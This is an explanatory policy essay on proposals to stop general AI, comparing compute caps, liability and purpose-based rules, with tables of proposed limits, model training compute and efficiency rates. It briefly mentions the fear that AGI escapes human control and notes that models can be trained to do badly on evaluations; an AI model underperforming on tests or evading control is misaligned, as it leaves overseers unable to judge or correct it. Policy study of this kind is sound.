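# Compute caps, liability and intended-purpose rules as ways to stop general AI

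## What it would mean to stop general AI, and who proposes which rule

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that would match or exceed human experts at most cognitive tasks and could act on its own. Several of the largest technology companies say they are trying to build one. Two groups think they should stop, but propose different laws. Safety advocates expect such a system to escape human control and perhaps cause human extinction. They want limits on computing power, control of AI chips and heavy liability. Ethics critics argue that nobody can properly test general systems, and that these systems already harm people and concentrate power. They want a stated purpose and documented training data for each system, along with audits and antitrust action.

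The two groups disagreed publicly in March 2023 over *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The Institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. The labs were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols. Meanwhile, policymakers would start on slower work: new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, audits and certification, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research. The Institute has since counted 31,810 signatures.

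Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied on 31 March. The Institute had cited *Stochastic Parrots*, their 2021 critique of ever-larger language models, in its first footnote as evidence of AI's risks. DAIR (2023), the Distributed AI Research Institute that Gebru founded, published their reply. They wrote that the harms that mattered were already happening: the exploitation of workers, data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the companies had made and shifted responsibility from the builders to the artefact. They wanted regulation to enforce transparency, so that people always know when they are looking at synthetic media and companies document and disclose their training data and model architectures. They also wanted builders to be accountable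 for their products' outputs.

The two documents propose more similar laws than their tone suggests. Both sides wanted watermarking, which the Parrots authors had proposed in 2021, and both wanted companies to answer for harm. Only the Institute wanted computing power tracked, and only the Parrots authors wanted training data disclosed. They disagreed mostly about the purpose of the laws. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published the same day as the reply, the Future of Life Institute denied that it was indifferent to present harms and said that the two concerns were compatible. Even so, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), virtually all critics of the 2023 open letters complained that the signatories had neglected the problems AI was already causing.

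The two communities seldom write together either. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers by keyword and found that 83.1% of collaborations joined authors from the same camp. Any two specialties would show some gap of this kind, but it may help explain why each camp drew up its rules with little reference to the other's. (They also write of "broad support" for the 2023 moratorium in both communities, which is hard to square with DAIR's reply.)

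In March 2023 neither side demanded an end to the pursuit of AGI, and the Institute still wrote about making AGI beneficial. Both later took firmer positions.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (*First Monday*, April 2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the ambition to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition and urge researchers to work on defined tasks instead. This historical claim has little bearing on which law would work, but their engineering argument is relevant: nobody can properly test the safety of a system that has no defined use. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), with Mitchell among the sixteen co-authors, ask the research community to replace the single goal of AGI with many specific ones.

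On the safety side the demand grew from a pause to a prohibition. The physicist Anthony Aguirre set it out in an essay that the Future of Life Institute published. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants governments to "close the gates" to AGI and to superintelligence, meaning a system far beyond the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He proposes four measures:

- compulsory accounting of the computing power that goes into AI
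- hard caps on that computing power
- strict liability, a duty to pay for harm whether or not the company was careless, for the most dangerous systems
- safety regulation in tiers, with the heaviest duties on the most capable systems

In October 2025 the Institute organised a shorter statement, whose signatories ranged from Prince Harry to Geoffrey Hinton (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). They called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The statement does not mention AGI, so a company could build a system equal to the best human experts without violating the prohibition.

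Both groups now oppose building general AI, but their reasons hardly overlap. Safety advocates fear that the companies will succeed, while ethics critics such as Gebru and Torres, who call AGI "an imagined system", object to the attempt whether or not it succeeds.

### Training, inference and FLOP

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, often billions, called weights. In training, a computer runs examples through the model, scores the output, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, repeating this an enormous number of times. For instance, if an image model gave the right label a low probability, the adjustment raises that probability slightly. Inference is the use of the finished model. Each answer requires further calculation but doesn't change the weights.

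Engineers measure both kinds of work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to make it, roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-4 by the estimate Aguirre uses. FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures speed. The difference matters legally because some proposals limit the total FLOP a developer may use for training, and others limit how fast the finished system may run.

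In 2023 the Institute said that most researchers considered training compute a good proxy for a model's power. Training compute has since become a less reliable proxy. Newer systems write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, check their own drafts, search the web and run programs. They also do better on hard problems when they use more computation at inference. Two systems trained with the same amount of compute can therefore differ considerably in ability.

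The other important distinction is between narrow and general-purpose models. A chess program may find a move that no human foresaw, but it can only play chess. A general-purpose model can do many distinct tasks, often including some its makers did not foresee, and developers can build it into many products. Aguirre points out that OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text, and that the model picked up many abilities its trainers had neither predicted nor intended. He takes this unpredictability as a reason to doubt that people can control such systems, while Gebru and Torres take it as a reason to doubt that people can test them.

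### Two definitions of AGI

A law against AGI needs to define it, but there is no agreed definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe an "illusion of consensus" in which people use the term as if they agreed on its meaning when they do not. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites reports that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defines it as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. A regulator using that test would have to rely on the company's accounts, and would identify AGI only some time after it had been achieved.

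Aguirre rejects "human level" as a measure because humans differ so much from one another and because a machine can be far better than us at one task and worse at another. He reads the letters A-G-I as three properties: autonomy (acting with little outside direction), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at them). AGI in the full sense combines high levels of all three, at or above the level of top human experts. In March 2025 he knew of no example. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the same overlap of three properties, along with ways to limit each one separately, such as restricting what an agent can do in the world, removing unwanted abilities from a trained model, or giving simple jobs to weaker systems.

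Aguirre's liability scheme follows from this definition. It is strictest for systems that combine all three properties and spares those that clearly lack one. Its weakness is that each property comes in degrees, and somebody has to measure all of them. Aguirre says that hard lines are more difficult to draw for AGI than for superintelligence.

Gebru and Torres define AGI by its lack of a specific application. An ordinary engineered product has one, so engineers can test whether it does that job safely. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper, Jaiswal (2025) highlights their description of AGI as an "everything system" and their preference for "well-defined, well-scoped systems". This leads to another kind of rule, under which the provider must say what a system is for and regulators judge it against that purpose.

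The definitions differ on systems already in use. Aguirre would not call a chatbot AGI if it will discuss any subject but takes no action by itself, because it has generality and perhaps intelligence but very little autonomy. Under his scheme, its maker would face only ordinary liability. Gebru and Torres would consider the same chatbot part of the problem, since they argue that the race for AGI has already produced unscoped and therefore unsafe systems. A self-driving car poses little difficulty for either definition, because it acts alone but has only one job. A highly capable autonomous agent is harder to classify if it could do almost anything but its maker states a single modest purpose for it. Aguirre would count it as AGI because of what it can do. Under a rule about stated purposes, the answer depends on whether the regulator also considers uses the maker didn't state.

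### Four aims

People who say they want to "stop" AGI may want any of four things, and a rule can achieve one of them without advancing the others.

The most demanding aim is that nobody builds AGI. Aguirre argues for stopping this early because once a company has spent heavily on a system, it will be under great pressure to use it, and somebody may steal or leak it. He accepts that such a ban has to be international, since a company can usually get round one country's ban by moving to another, and that it has to start with a decision by at least China and the United States.

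Preventing the sale of AGI requires much less. Regulators check a product before it reaches customers, as they do with a drug or a medical device. Aguirre complains that the EU's 2024 AI Act at best keeps dangerous systems off the European market and does not stop anyone from developing them. For example, a company could train AGI and use it only internally, perhaps to design its next model, without selling anything.

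The 2023 letter aimed for delay, and the Institute admitted at the time that the work it hoped for would take longer than six months. The 2025 statement is closer to a delay than a ban, despite its wording, but it sets conditions instead of a date. Aguirre also accepts that humanity might one day choose to build more powerful and independent systems, once it has the science and institutions to do so safely. Gebru and Torres name no such condition. As written, their objection is more permanent, although they address it to researchers and propose no criminal or civil penalty.

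The last aim is to make AI systems, including general ones, safer or less harmful. Watermarks, audits, disclosure of training data and funding for safety research all serve this aim. A company could comply with all of these measures and still work towards AGI. The added cost might slow it down, but only as a side effect.

Few ethics critics have offered their proposals as ways to prevent AGI, so it would be unfair to fault most of them if those proposals would not prevent it. DAIR's reply said that concern should fall on present exploitation, not imaginary minds. A disclosure law that got artists paid, or let an applicant find out why a system had turned her down, would have done what its supporters wanted even if a company built AGI the following year. It is still fair to ask whether such a law would prevent AGI. Safety advocates do aim at prevention, but even they do not claim that each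 measure would achieve it alone. Aguirre thinks a compute cap could probably prevent a runaway to superintelligence, but he doubts that it would prevent AGI unless the cap were quite low, so he adds liability and regulation.

### Four questions for every rule

Whatever its author's aim, a rule's effect on AGI depends on the answers to four questions.

1. What fact triggers it? It might be a quantity of FLOP, a combination of abilities, a missing statement of purpose, a share of a market or an injury to somebody. Some of these are easy to measure and only loosely connected with danger. Others are close to the danger and hard to measure.
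2. When does it act: before training, before sale or after harm? Only a rule of the first kind forbids the building of AGI directly. The other two have to work through the developer's expectation of losing a market or a lawsuit.
3. Whom does it reach? A rule may bind a handful of large companies and miss smaller developers, firms abroad or armies. Aguirre notes that the EU AI Act exempts military AI and that its enforcement against American firms is weak.
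4. Does it hold as methods improve? Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and a line that catches dangerous systems today may miss them in a few years.

The same questions can be applied to the 2023 letter. It asked for a pause on training models "more powerful than GPT-4", a phrase with no agreed meaning, and within days the Institute was suggesting a threshold of training compute as a stand-in. The pause would have applied as early as possible, before training, and to very few companies, since few could afford such a model. It would have lasted six months, too short a time for better methods to undermine it. But the letter was a request with no legal force, and no government turned it into a moratorium. Roytburg and Miller observe that the largest firms continued towards AGI.

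## Caps on training compute

A compute cap makes it illegal to use more than a set amount of computation to make or run an AI system. A compute threshold is milder because a developer who crosses it may continue, but must take on duties such as reporting the training run or testing the model for dangerous abilities.

Governments have already tried compute thresholds. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and a lower one of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on taking office. California's legislature passed a bill covering models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP if the compute also cost more than $100 million, but the governor vetoed it. The EU's AI Act places duties on models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an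 article in the *George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, endorses this kind of use. It argues that thresholds should pick out models for closer scrutiny, because compute is too rough a measure of risk to be relied on alone.

A cap does settle the matter alone, so it needs a stronger argument. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, made an early attempt. The main provision of the treaty, which he drafted with Akash Wasil, is a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. Aguirre sets out his own cap in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. A much lower one comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants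 to halt progress towards superintelligence. (They call their prohibition a "Strict Threshold", so the name of a limit is a poor guide to whether it is a cap.)

### Why limit compute?

The case for a cap is that the only known way to make powerful general models takes vast amounts of compute, and officials can count compute, so a limit on it also limits how capable models can become.

The evidence that general models need so much compute comes from how they have improved. A language model's error on text that was not in its training data falls along a fairly smooth curve as developers add compute, data and weights. Researchers call these curves scaling laws. Developers have acted on them, and the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) puts the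 growth over fourteen years at 1.5 billion times, which is about the same annual rate.

As compute increases, useful abilities improve less smoothly than error does. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and the underlying improvement is gradual. Either way, nobody can tell from a scaling curve when a model will become dangerous, so anyone who proposes a cap has to guess where to set it.

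The claim about vast compute also applies only to general models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed very little compute compared with a leading language model. *The role of compute thresholds* describes how researchers reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, so that it searched for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, it generated tens of thousands of candidate poisons. A cap high enough to permit ordinary AI research would miss systems like these. This is not an objection to using a cap to stop AGI, but it means that such a cap would not prevent every serious harm.

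Counting compute is fairly easy. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the top speed of each, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the number of seconds they run. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take 7.3 days to perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. This assumes the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their top speed. At the same settings, 100,000 H100s would need nearly four months to perform 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Developers make this calculation before they start because they have to book the chips, and cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour.

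Limiting capability directly would be better, and Scher and colleagues say they would prefer it, but no one can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. Testing the finished model is too late if the law is meant to prevent the model from ever existing. Evaluators also choose different tests, developers can train a model to do badly on them, and Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that tests cannot reveal dangers nobody has thought to look for.

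The weakest step in the argument for compute caps is the assumption that limiting compute limits capability. Aguirre calls a compute limit "somewhat blunt" because compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Developers can make a model much more capable after the main training run, for example by training it further on selected examples or teaching it to use tools. According to *The role of compute thresholds*, many of these methods improve capability as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would, at a small fraction of the cost. More compute at inference and better training methods also increase capability. A cap on the main training run therefore sets an upper limit on capability only if something else limits these other sources of improvement.

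### The proposed limits

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that four specify limits. The table below lists three of those four and Miotti's 2023 treaty.

| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Other prohibitions | Oversight begins at | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | AGI and superintelligence by name | 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | AGI and superintelligence, until people can control them |
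| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Further training of existing models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Superintelligence, and any AGI that could automate AI research |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, as Koopmanschap and Barten list it | – | – | "Dangerously powerful" systems |
| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Running a system faster than 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s | Superintelligence |

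The figure for Al Ramiah and colleagues is less certain than the others. They mention 10<sup>25</sup> as an "initial ceiling" of the kind that regulatory proposals cite, but they write that crossing it would bring closer scrutiny, which sounds more like a threshold than a ban. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a strict limit. Since Koopmanschap worked on both papers, the group probably had a ban in mind.

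Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than the two at the top of the table, mainly because he means it to stop superintelligence and leaves AGI to liability and licensing. He set it above the training compute of any system that existed when he wrote, so it would have stopped nobody at first. His cap is too high to prevent AGI as well, which he says would require a "quite low" one.

The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* place a system that is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence but stays below both caps in a tier with very heavy duties. The developer must get a safety plan approved before training and, before release, guarantee that the risk of major harm stays within set bounds. This would be hard, perhaps impossible with present methods, but it is a lawful route to AGI. There is no lawful route above the caps until countries agree to lift them. Aguirre hopes that liability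 will persuade companies not to take the lawful route, so the caps alone would not achieve the goal in his chapter's title.

His own examples suggest that he is right not to rely on the cap alone. He rates self-driving cars as strong in autonomy, GPT-4 as strong in generality, and o3, a later OpenAI model, as strong in intelligence. He rates MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, as strong in both generality and intelligence. All of these systems existed when he wrote, so all were below the cap. By his account, each of the three properties that define AGI had already appeared below the cap, and MuZero had two of them.

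Scher and colleagues are also mainly worried about superintelligence, but they want progress to halt earlier, before anyone builds an AGI that could do AI research. They think such an AGI might find better training methods too quickly for any limit on compute to keep up. They also say that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need and that setting the limit too high could be catastrophic. They therefore set the limit slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, which leaves some room for methods to improve.

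Scher and colleagues defend a cap below the training compute of existing models by pointing to arms control. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. The treaty shows that states have sometimes accepted such limits, although the warships were public property and private companies own most of the models. Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet. Aguirre's proposed cap is much easier to accept because it would not take away anything that anyone already has.

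Different aims don't explain every difference between the proposed caps, and Miotti's own figure has changed. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan he wrote with others, has a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and a speed limit of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Like Aguirre's plan, it would require licences from 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP upwards. Both plans therefore rely on officials to refuse dangerous projects that fall below their high caps. If the officials are too lenient, or the company's evidence is wrong, the cap offers no protection until much later.

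The low cap also has a gap, because it does not remove models that already exist. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using those, so they instead limit further training to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. They set no cap on inference, which they say would require more invasive controls, so the owner of a dangerous model could keep running it without breaking the training limit. Their agreement therefore works only if countries sign it before anyone trains such a model.

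### What counts towards the cap

The compute limits in these proposals mean little without a rule for what counts toward them, and there is no agreed standard. Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad mass of data. They leave out test runs and everything the developer does to the model afterwards.

Aguirre starts at the other end, with a finished output, and works backwards. Take any answer that a model gives. If a computation could have changed that answer by coming out differently, it belongs to what he calls the "compute causal graph" of the answer. This includes the work of producing the answer, the training of the model and the preparation of its data. If some of the data came from another AI model, the computations behind that model count too, and so on back until a person has made a significant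 change to the material. For common cases this gives fairly simple rules:

- A single model trained on data that people made counts at the figure developers customarily report.
- Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller set of examples, adds to the total, as does any computing that went into preparing those examples.
- Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", adds the teacher's training compute to the student's.
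- Trial models that people discard on their own judgment do not count.

Distillation shows how much depends on the rule. Suppose a company spends 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on a teacher and then 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on a student. Under Aguirre's rule the student's total is

5 × 10<sup>26</sup> + 0.01 × 10<sup>26</sup> = 5.01 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP,

plus the much smaller cost of generating the teacher's outputs. If only the last run counts, the total is 10<sup>24</sup>. It is the same model with the same abilities, but one official figure is 501 times the other.

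Under a cap of 10<sup>27</sup>, the student is legal by either count. The choice of count would begin to matter if the company used two separate teachers of that size, since Aguirre's count would then total 1.001 × 10<sup>27</sup>, just over the cap. (If both teachers grew out of one base model, the base model's training would presumably count only once, because the graph is a set of computations.) Under a cap of 10<sup>24</sup>, the student is exactly at the limit and legal by the last-run count, but hundreds of times over it by Aguirre's. A country that adopted the low cap with the usual last-run count would let a company keep one large old model and train capable students from it for years.

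Scher and colleagues propose a second check that might catch this. Before starting any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the developer must submit all the training code and data and get written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors. The run may use only approved methods. The inspectors could notice that the data came from a larger model and refuse permission. This check depends on their judgment, whereas Aguirre's rule can be applied by arithmetic.

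Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that if a limit applies to each chip or device separately, a developer could evade it by splitting one large run into many small ones. Aguirre's tally also deals with this, because it works backwards from the output and counts all the small runs that contributed to the final model.

Aguirre's method also has difficulties. He does not say how much a person must alter a teacher model's output before the teacher's compute stops counting toward the new model's total, so a company might avoid the count by paying people to edit the text lightly. Much of the text on the web now comes from AI models, so a strict reading would require every developer to trace the origins of web pages. A developer who distils another company's model may not know how much compute went into it. Aguirre would start with quarterly good-faith estimates and later move to totals that the hardware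 certifies cryptographically, which would help with new models but not old ones.

The exemption for discarded trials could also be abused. A company could train ten models at 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP each, keep the best, and report only 9 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Scher and colleagues are stricter, since their definition of a training run includes large-scale searches for the settings that work best. A developer might also claim that operations on numbers with fewer digits should count for less, because chips can perform more of them per second. Scher and colleagues count either the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

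Aguirre's speed limit needs its own accounting rule. He defines the rate as the compute behind each new output divided by the time it takes to appear, and he suggests the total speed of the computer cluster as an approximation. By his figures, 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s is very roughly 100,000 H100s. The approximation makes sense for a single system working on one problem, or for thousands of copies that exchange messages. It fits badly where a data centre runs one model for a million unrelated customers, because none of their conversations affects the others. His definition would seem to count the compute for each conversation separately, but the approximation would add it all together, so a regulator would have to choose between the two methods.

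### The caps applied to existing models

Companies often keep their training compute secret, so most figures for individual models are outsiders' estimates. The estimate below for xAI's Grok 4 is from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models. The estimates for the three smallest models are the ones Scher and colleagues use.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Against a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> | Against a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> |
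|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 0.3% of the cap | 3 times over |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 0.4% | 4 times over |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 0.5% | 5 times over |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 2% | 20 times over |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 50% | 500 times over |

All five models would be legal under Aguirre's cap, but none could be trained from scratch under the cap of 10<sup>24</sup>. A cap of 10<sup>25</sup> would allow the three smallest and forbid GPT-4 and Grok 4. The lowest cap would bind dozens of developers, well beyond the few that can afford to train a model like Grok 4. A purely American cap would not have applied to DeepSeek-V3, which belongs to a Chinese company.

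The high cap might soon have forced the largest developers to change their plans. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about half the training compute the cap would have allowed. If the largest training runs had kept growing four- to fivefold a year, they would have doubled in five or six months, and some developer would have passed 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP around the beginning of 2026, less than a year after Aguirre proposed the figure in March 2025. The cost of chips, or a shift of spending from training to inference, could have delayed this.

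The table also shows that a model's ability is only loosely related to its training compute. Scher and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3 as near the state of the art in August 2025, though Grok 4 took about 170 times as much compute. Even if Grok 4 was clearly the better model, it was nowhere near 170 times better, and a company that could not afford the larger run could still compete.

### Does a cap accept the companies' story?

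Ethics critics have a reason to distrust compute caps. In its reply to the 2023 letter, DAIR complained that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerates what the companies have made, and a cap on FLOP can look like the same exaggeration. The companies tell investors that more compute brings more intelligence and that enough of it will bring AGI. A government that forbids large training runs for that reason appears to agree. The advocates encourage this reading when they use language like that of Al Ramiah and colleagues, who call total compute "a key determinant of model capabilities".

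The case for a cap holds even if the companies are wrong, because it needs only the weaker claim that nobody has yet made a powerful general model without a great deal of compute. Suppose that scale has been necessary so far but isn't sufficient, and that a run of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP would produce a slightly better chatbot at enormous expense. A cap would then save that money and perhaps deprive people of a useful product, but it would leave nobody in more danger. Somebody who thinks that scaling is mostly hype can therefore consistently support a cap, although they may consider it a low priority for legislators.

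A cap on training compute will fail if general AI can be built without large-scale training. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would not hold if another approach to AI succeeded with far less compute, and Aguirre allows that the amount of computation could become "largely irrelevant". Existing models only loosely support the claim that scale is necessary. All the models in the table took more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, but DeepSeek-V3 shows that a competitive model can need far less compute than the largest training runs use. This is a better reason to doubt a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP than one of 10<sup>24</sup>.

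The level of the cap also determines whether ethics critics would gain anything. A cap of 10<sup>27</sup> would not have affected GPT-4 or anything they complained about in 2023. Under a cap of 10<sup>24</sup>, OpenAI could not lawfully have trained GPT-4, but smaller models would still have produced synthetic media and learned from artists' work without permission.

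## How a fixed cap weakens, and the limits proposed in its place

A cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be strictest on the day it took effect, because developers could still make better models without exceeding it. They have at least four ways to do this.

A fixed compute cap weakens partly because algorithms improve. A more efficient way to use data, a better training procedure or a new architecture (the arrangement of a model's calculations) lets a developer get the same ability from fewer FLOP. Other developers can easily copy such a method once somebody publishes it, and an inspector who counts chips will not notice.

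Reinforcement learning after pre-training also adds ability. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and further training makes the steps that led to good scores more likely. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that OpenAI's own figures show little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. This suggests that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and the move to models that reason at length before answering.

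Whether reinforcement learning counts towards a limit depends on the law. According to *The role of compute thresholds*, the EU's AI Act counts all compute meant to improve a model before release, including compute for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new model only if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is thirty times the total training compute that a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would allow.

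Developers can also let a finished model compute for longer on each problem. They already have the hardware, because serving a popular model to all its users can take several orders of magnitude more compute than training it did. A company could use part of that capacity on a single hard task. A cap on training alone doesn't restrict this, but Aguirre's speed limit is meant to.

Finally, AI systems now do some of the AI research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in November 2026 that AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of the company's latest models, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He attributed OpenAI's faster progress in pre-training that year mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. But he thought an avalanche of fundamental advances could come as soon as 2027.

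### How long a cap would hold

A simple formula shows how quickly better methods wear a cap down. Suppose a capability takes C FLOP to train today, and the amount needed falls by a factor of g every year. After t years a developer needs C / g<sup>t</sup>. This equals the cap, K, when

t = ln(C / K) / ln(g).

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is 500 times a cap of 10<sup>24</sup>. If the compute needed to match its capability falls threefold a year, an equally capable model fits under the cap after ln(500) / ln(3) = 6.21 / 1.10, or about 5.7 years. The table shows the same calculation for other starting points and rates.

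| Compute needed today | Cap | Years at 3× a year | At 6× | At 16× | At 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4, 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | 5.7 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Imaginary system, 10<sup>28</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | 8.4 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Imaginary system, 10<sup>28</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

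If the first AGI would take 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP with today's methods, Aguirre's cap would keep it out of reach for about two years at the slowest rate of improvement and seven months at the fastest. The cap of 10<sup>24</sup> would last longer, but not a thousand times longer, because each tenfold cut in a cap adds the same amount of time, about 2.1 years if methods become three times as efficient each year.

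The formula assumes a steady rate, which may be wrong if AI systems speed up research. If they doubled the pace of research, two years of improvements would arrive in one. The yearly gain would rise from threefold to ninefold, and the 5.7 years for Grok 4 would shrink to 2.8.

### Where the efficiency estimates come from

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) compared how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. That is roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. *The role of compute thresholds* cites similar research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. A later analysis from Epoch AI put many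 tests on a single scale and pointed to a higher rate of around sixfold a year.

The two highest rates come from Aaron Scher, who also worked on the MIRI agreement. In a late 2025 blog post, he estimated the least training compute that any model released from 2023 to 2025 had needed to reach each level of ability. That minimum fell by a median of about sixteenfold a year, or about sixtyfold in an average weighted by his own judgement. He warned that the analysis was quick and might contain major mistakes.

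These figures differ so much partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked only at pre-training. Scher also included everything developers do afterwards, which is closer to what a regulator needs to know, since a small model that matches a large one is equally dangerous however it was trained. But some of the gain comes from distillation, and developers would lose much of that benefit if a cap counted the teacher model's compute. The sixtyfold figure therefore probably overstates the rate of progress once training is capped.

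Threefold looks more like a minimum for recent years. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, was clearly better, and used six to seven times less compute. That is just under threefold a year, without counting the improvement in ability.

Efficiency gains found in large runs may not carry over fully to small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with and without important innovations of the previous decade. Together with results from other papers, these experiments explained less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, while Ho and colleagues' estimate implied about 22,000-fold. Most of the explained gain came from the switch from older networks called LSTMs to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run.

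This result favours low caps. If a method saves a lot of compute at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and little at 10<sup>24</sup>, small runs improve more slowly than the headline rate, and the table overstates how fast the lower cap weakens. I would not rely on this as heavily as a regulator might, because researchers who could no longer train large models would start looking for methods that work on small ones.

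### Hooker's critique and the California veto

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the general case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and training had repeatedly allowed small models to beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier. A threshold fixed in law would therefore soon apply to the wrong models, she argued. If governments insisted on thresholds, she wanted them adjusted to each year's models and combined with other measures of risk.

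*The role of compute thresholds* accepts much of this, so it treats compute only as a first filter and calls for some mechanism for updating the number. This answers the objection well for a threshold, where a mistake may only mean that a harmless model gets an unnecessary test. It helps a cap much less, because a cap has no second stage to correct the mistake. Hooker's remedy, a limit that follows each year's models, doesn't suit a cap either, because it would rise as models grew and a ban on AGI needs a limit that falls.

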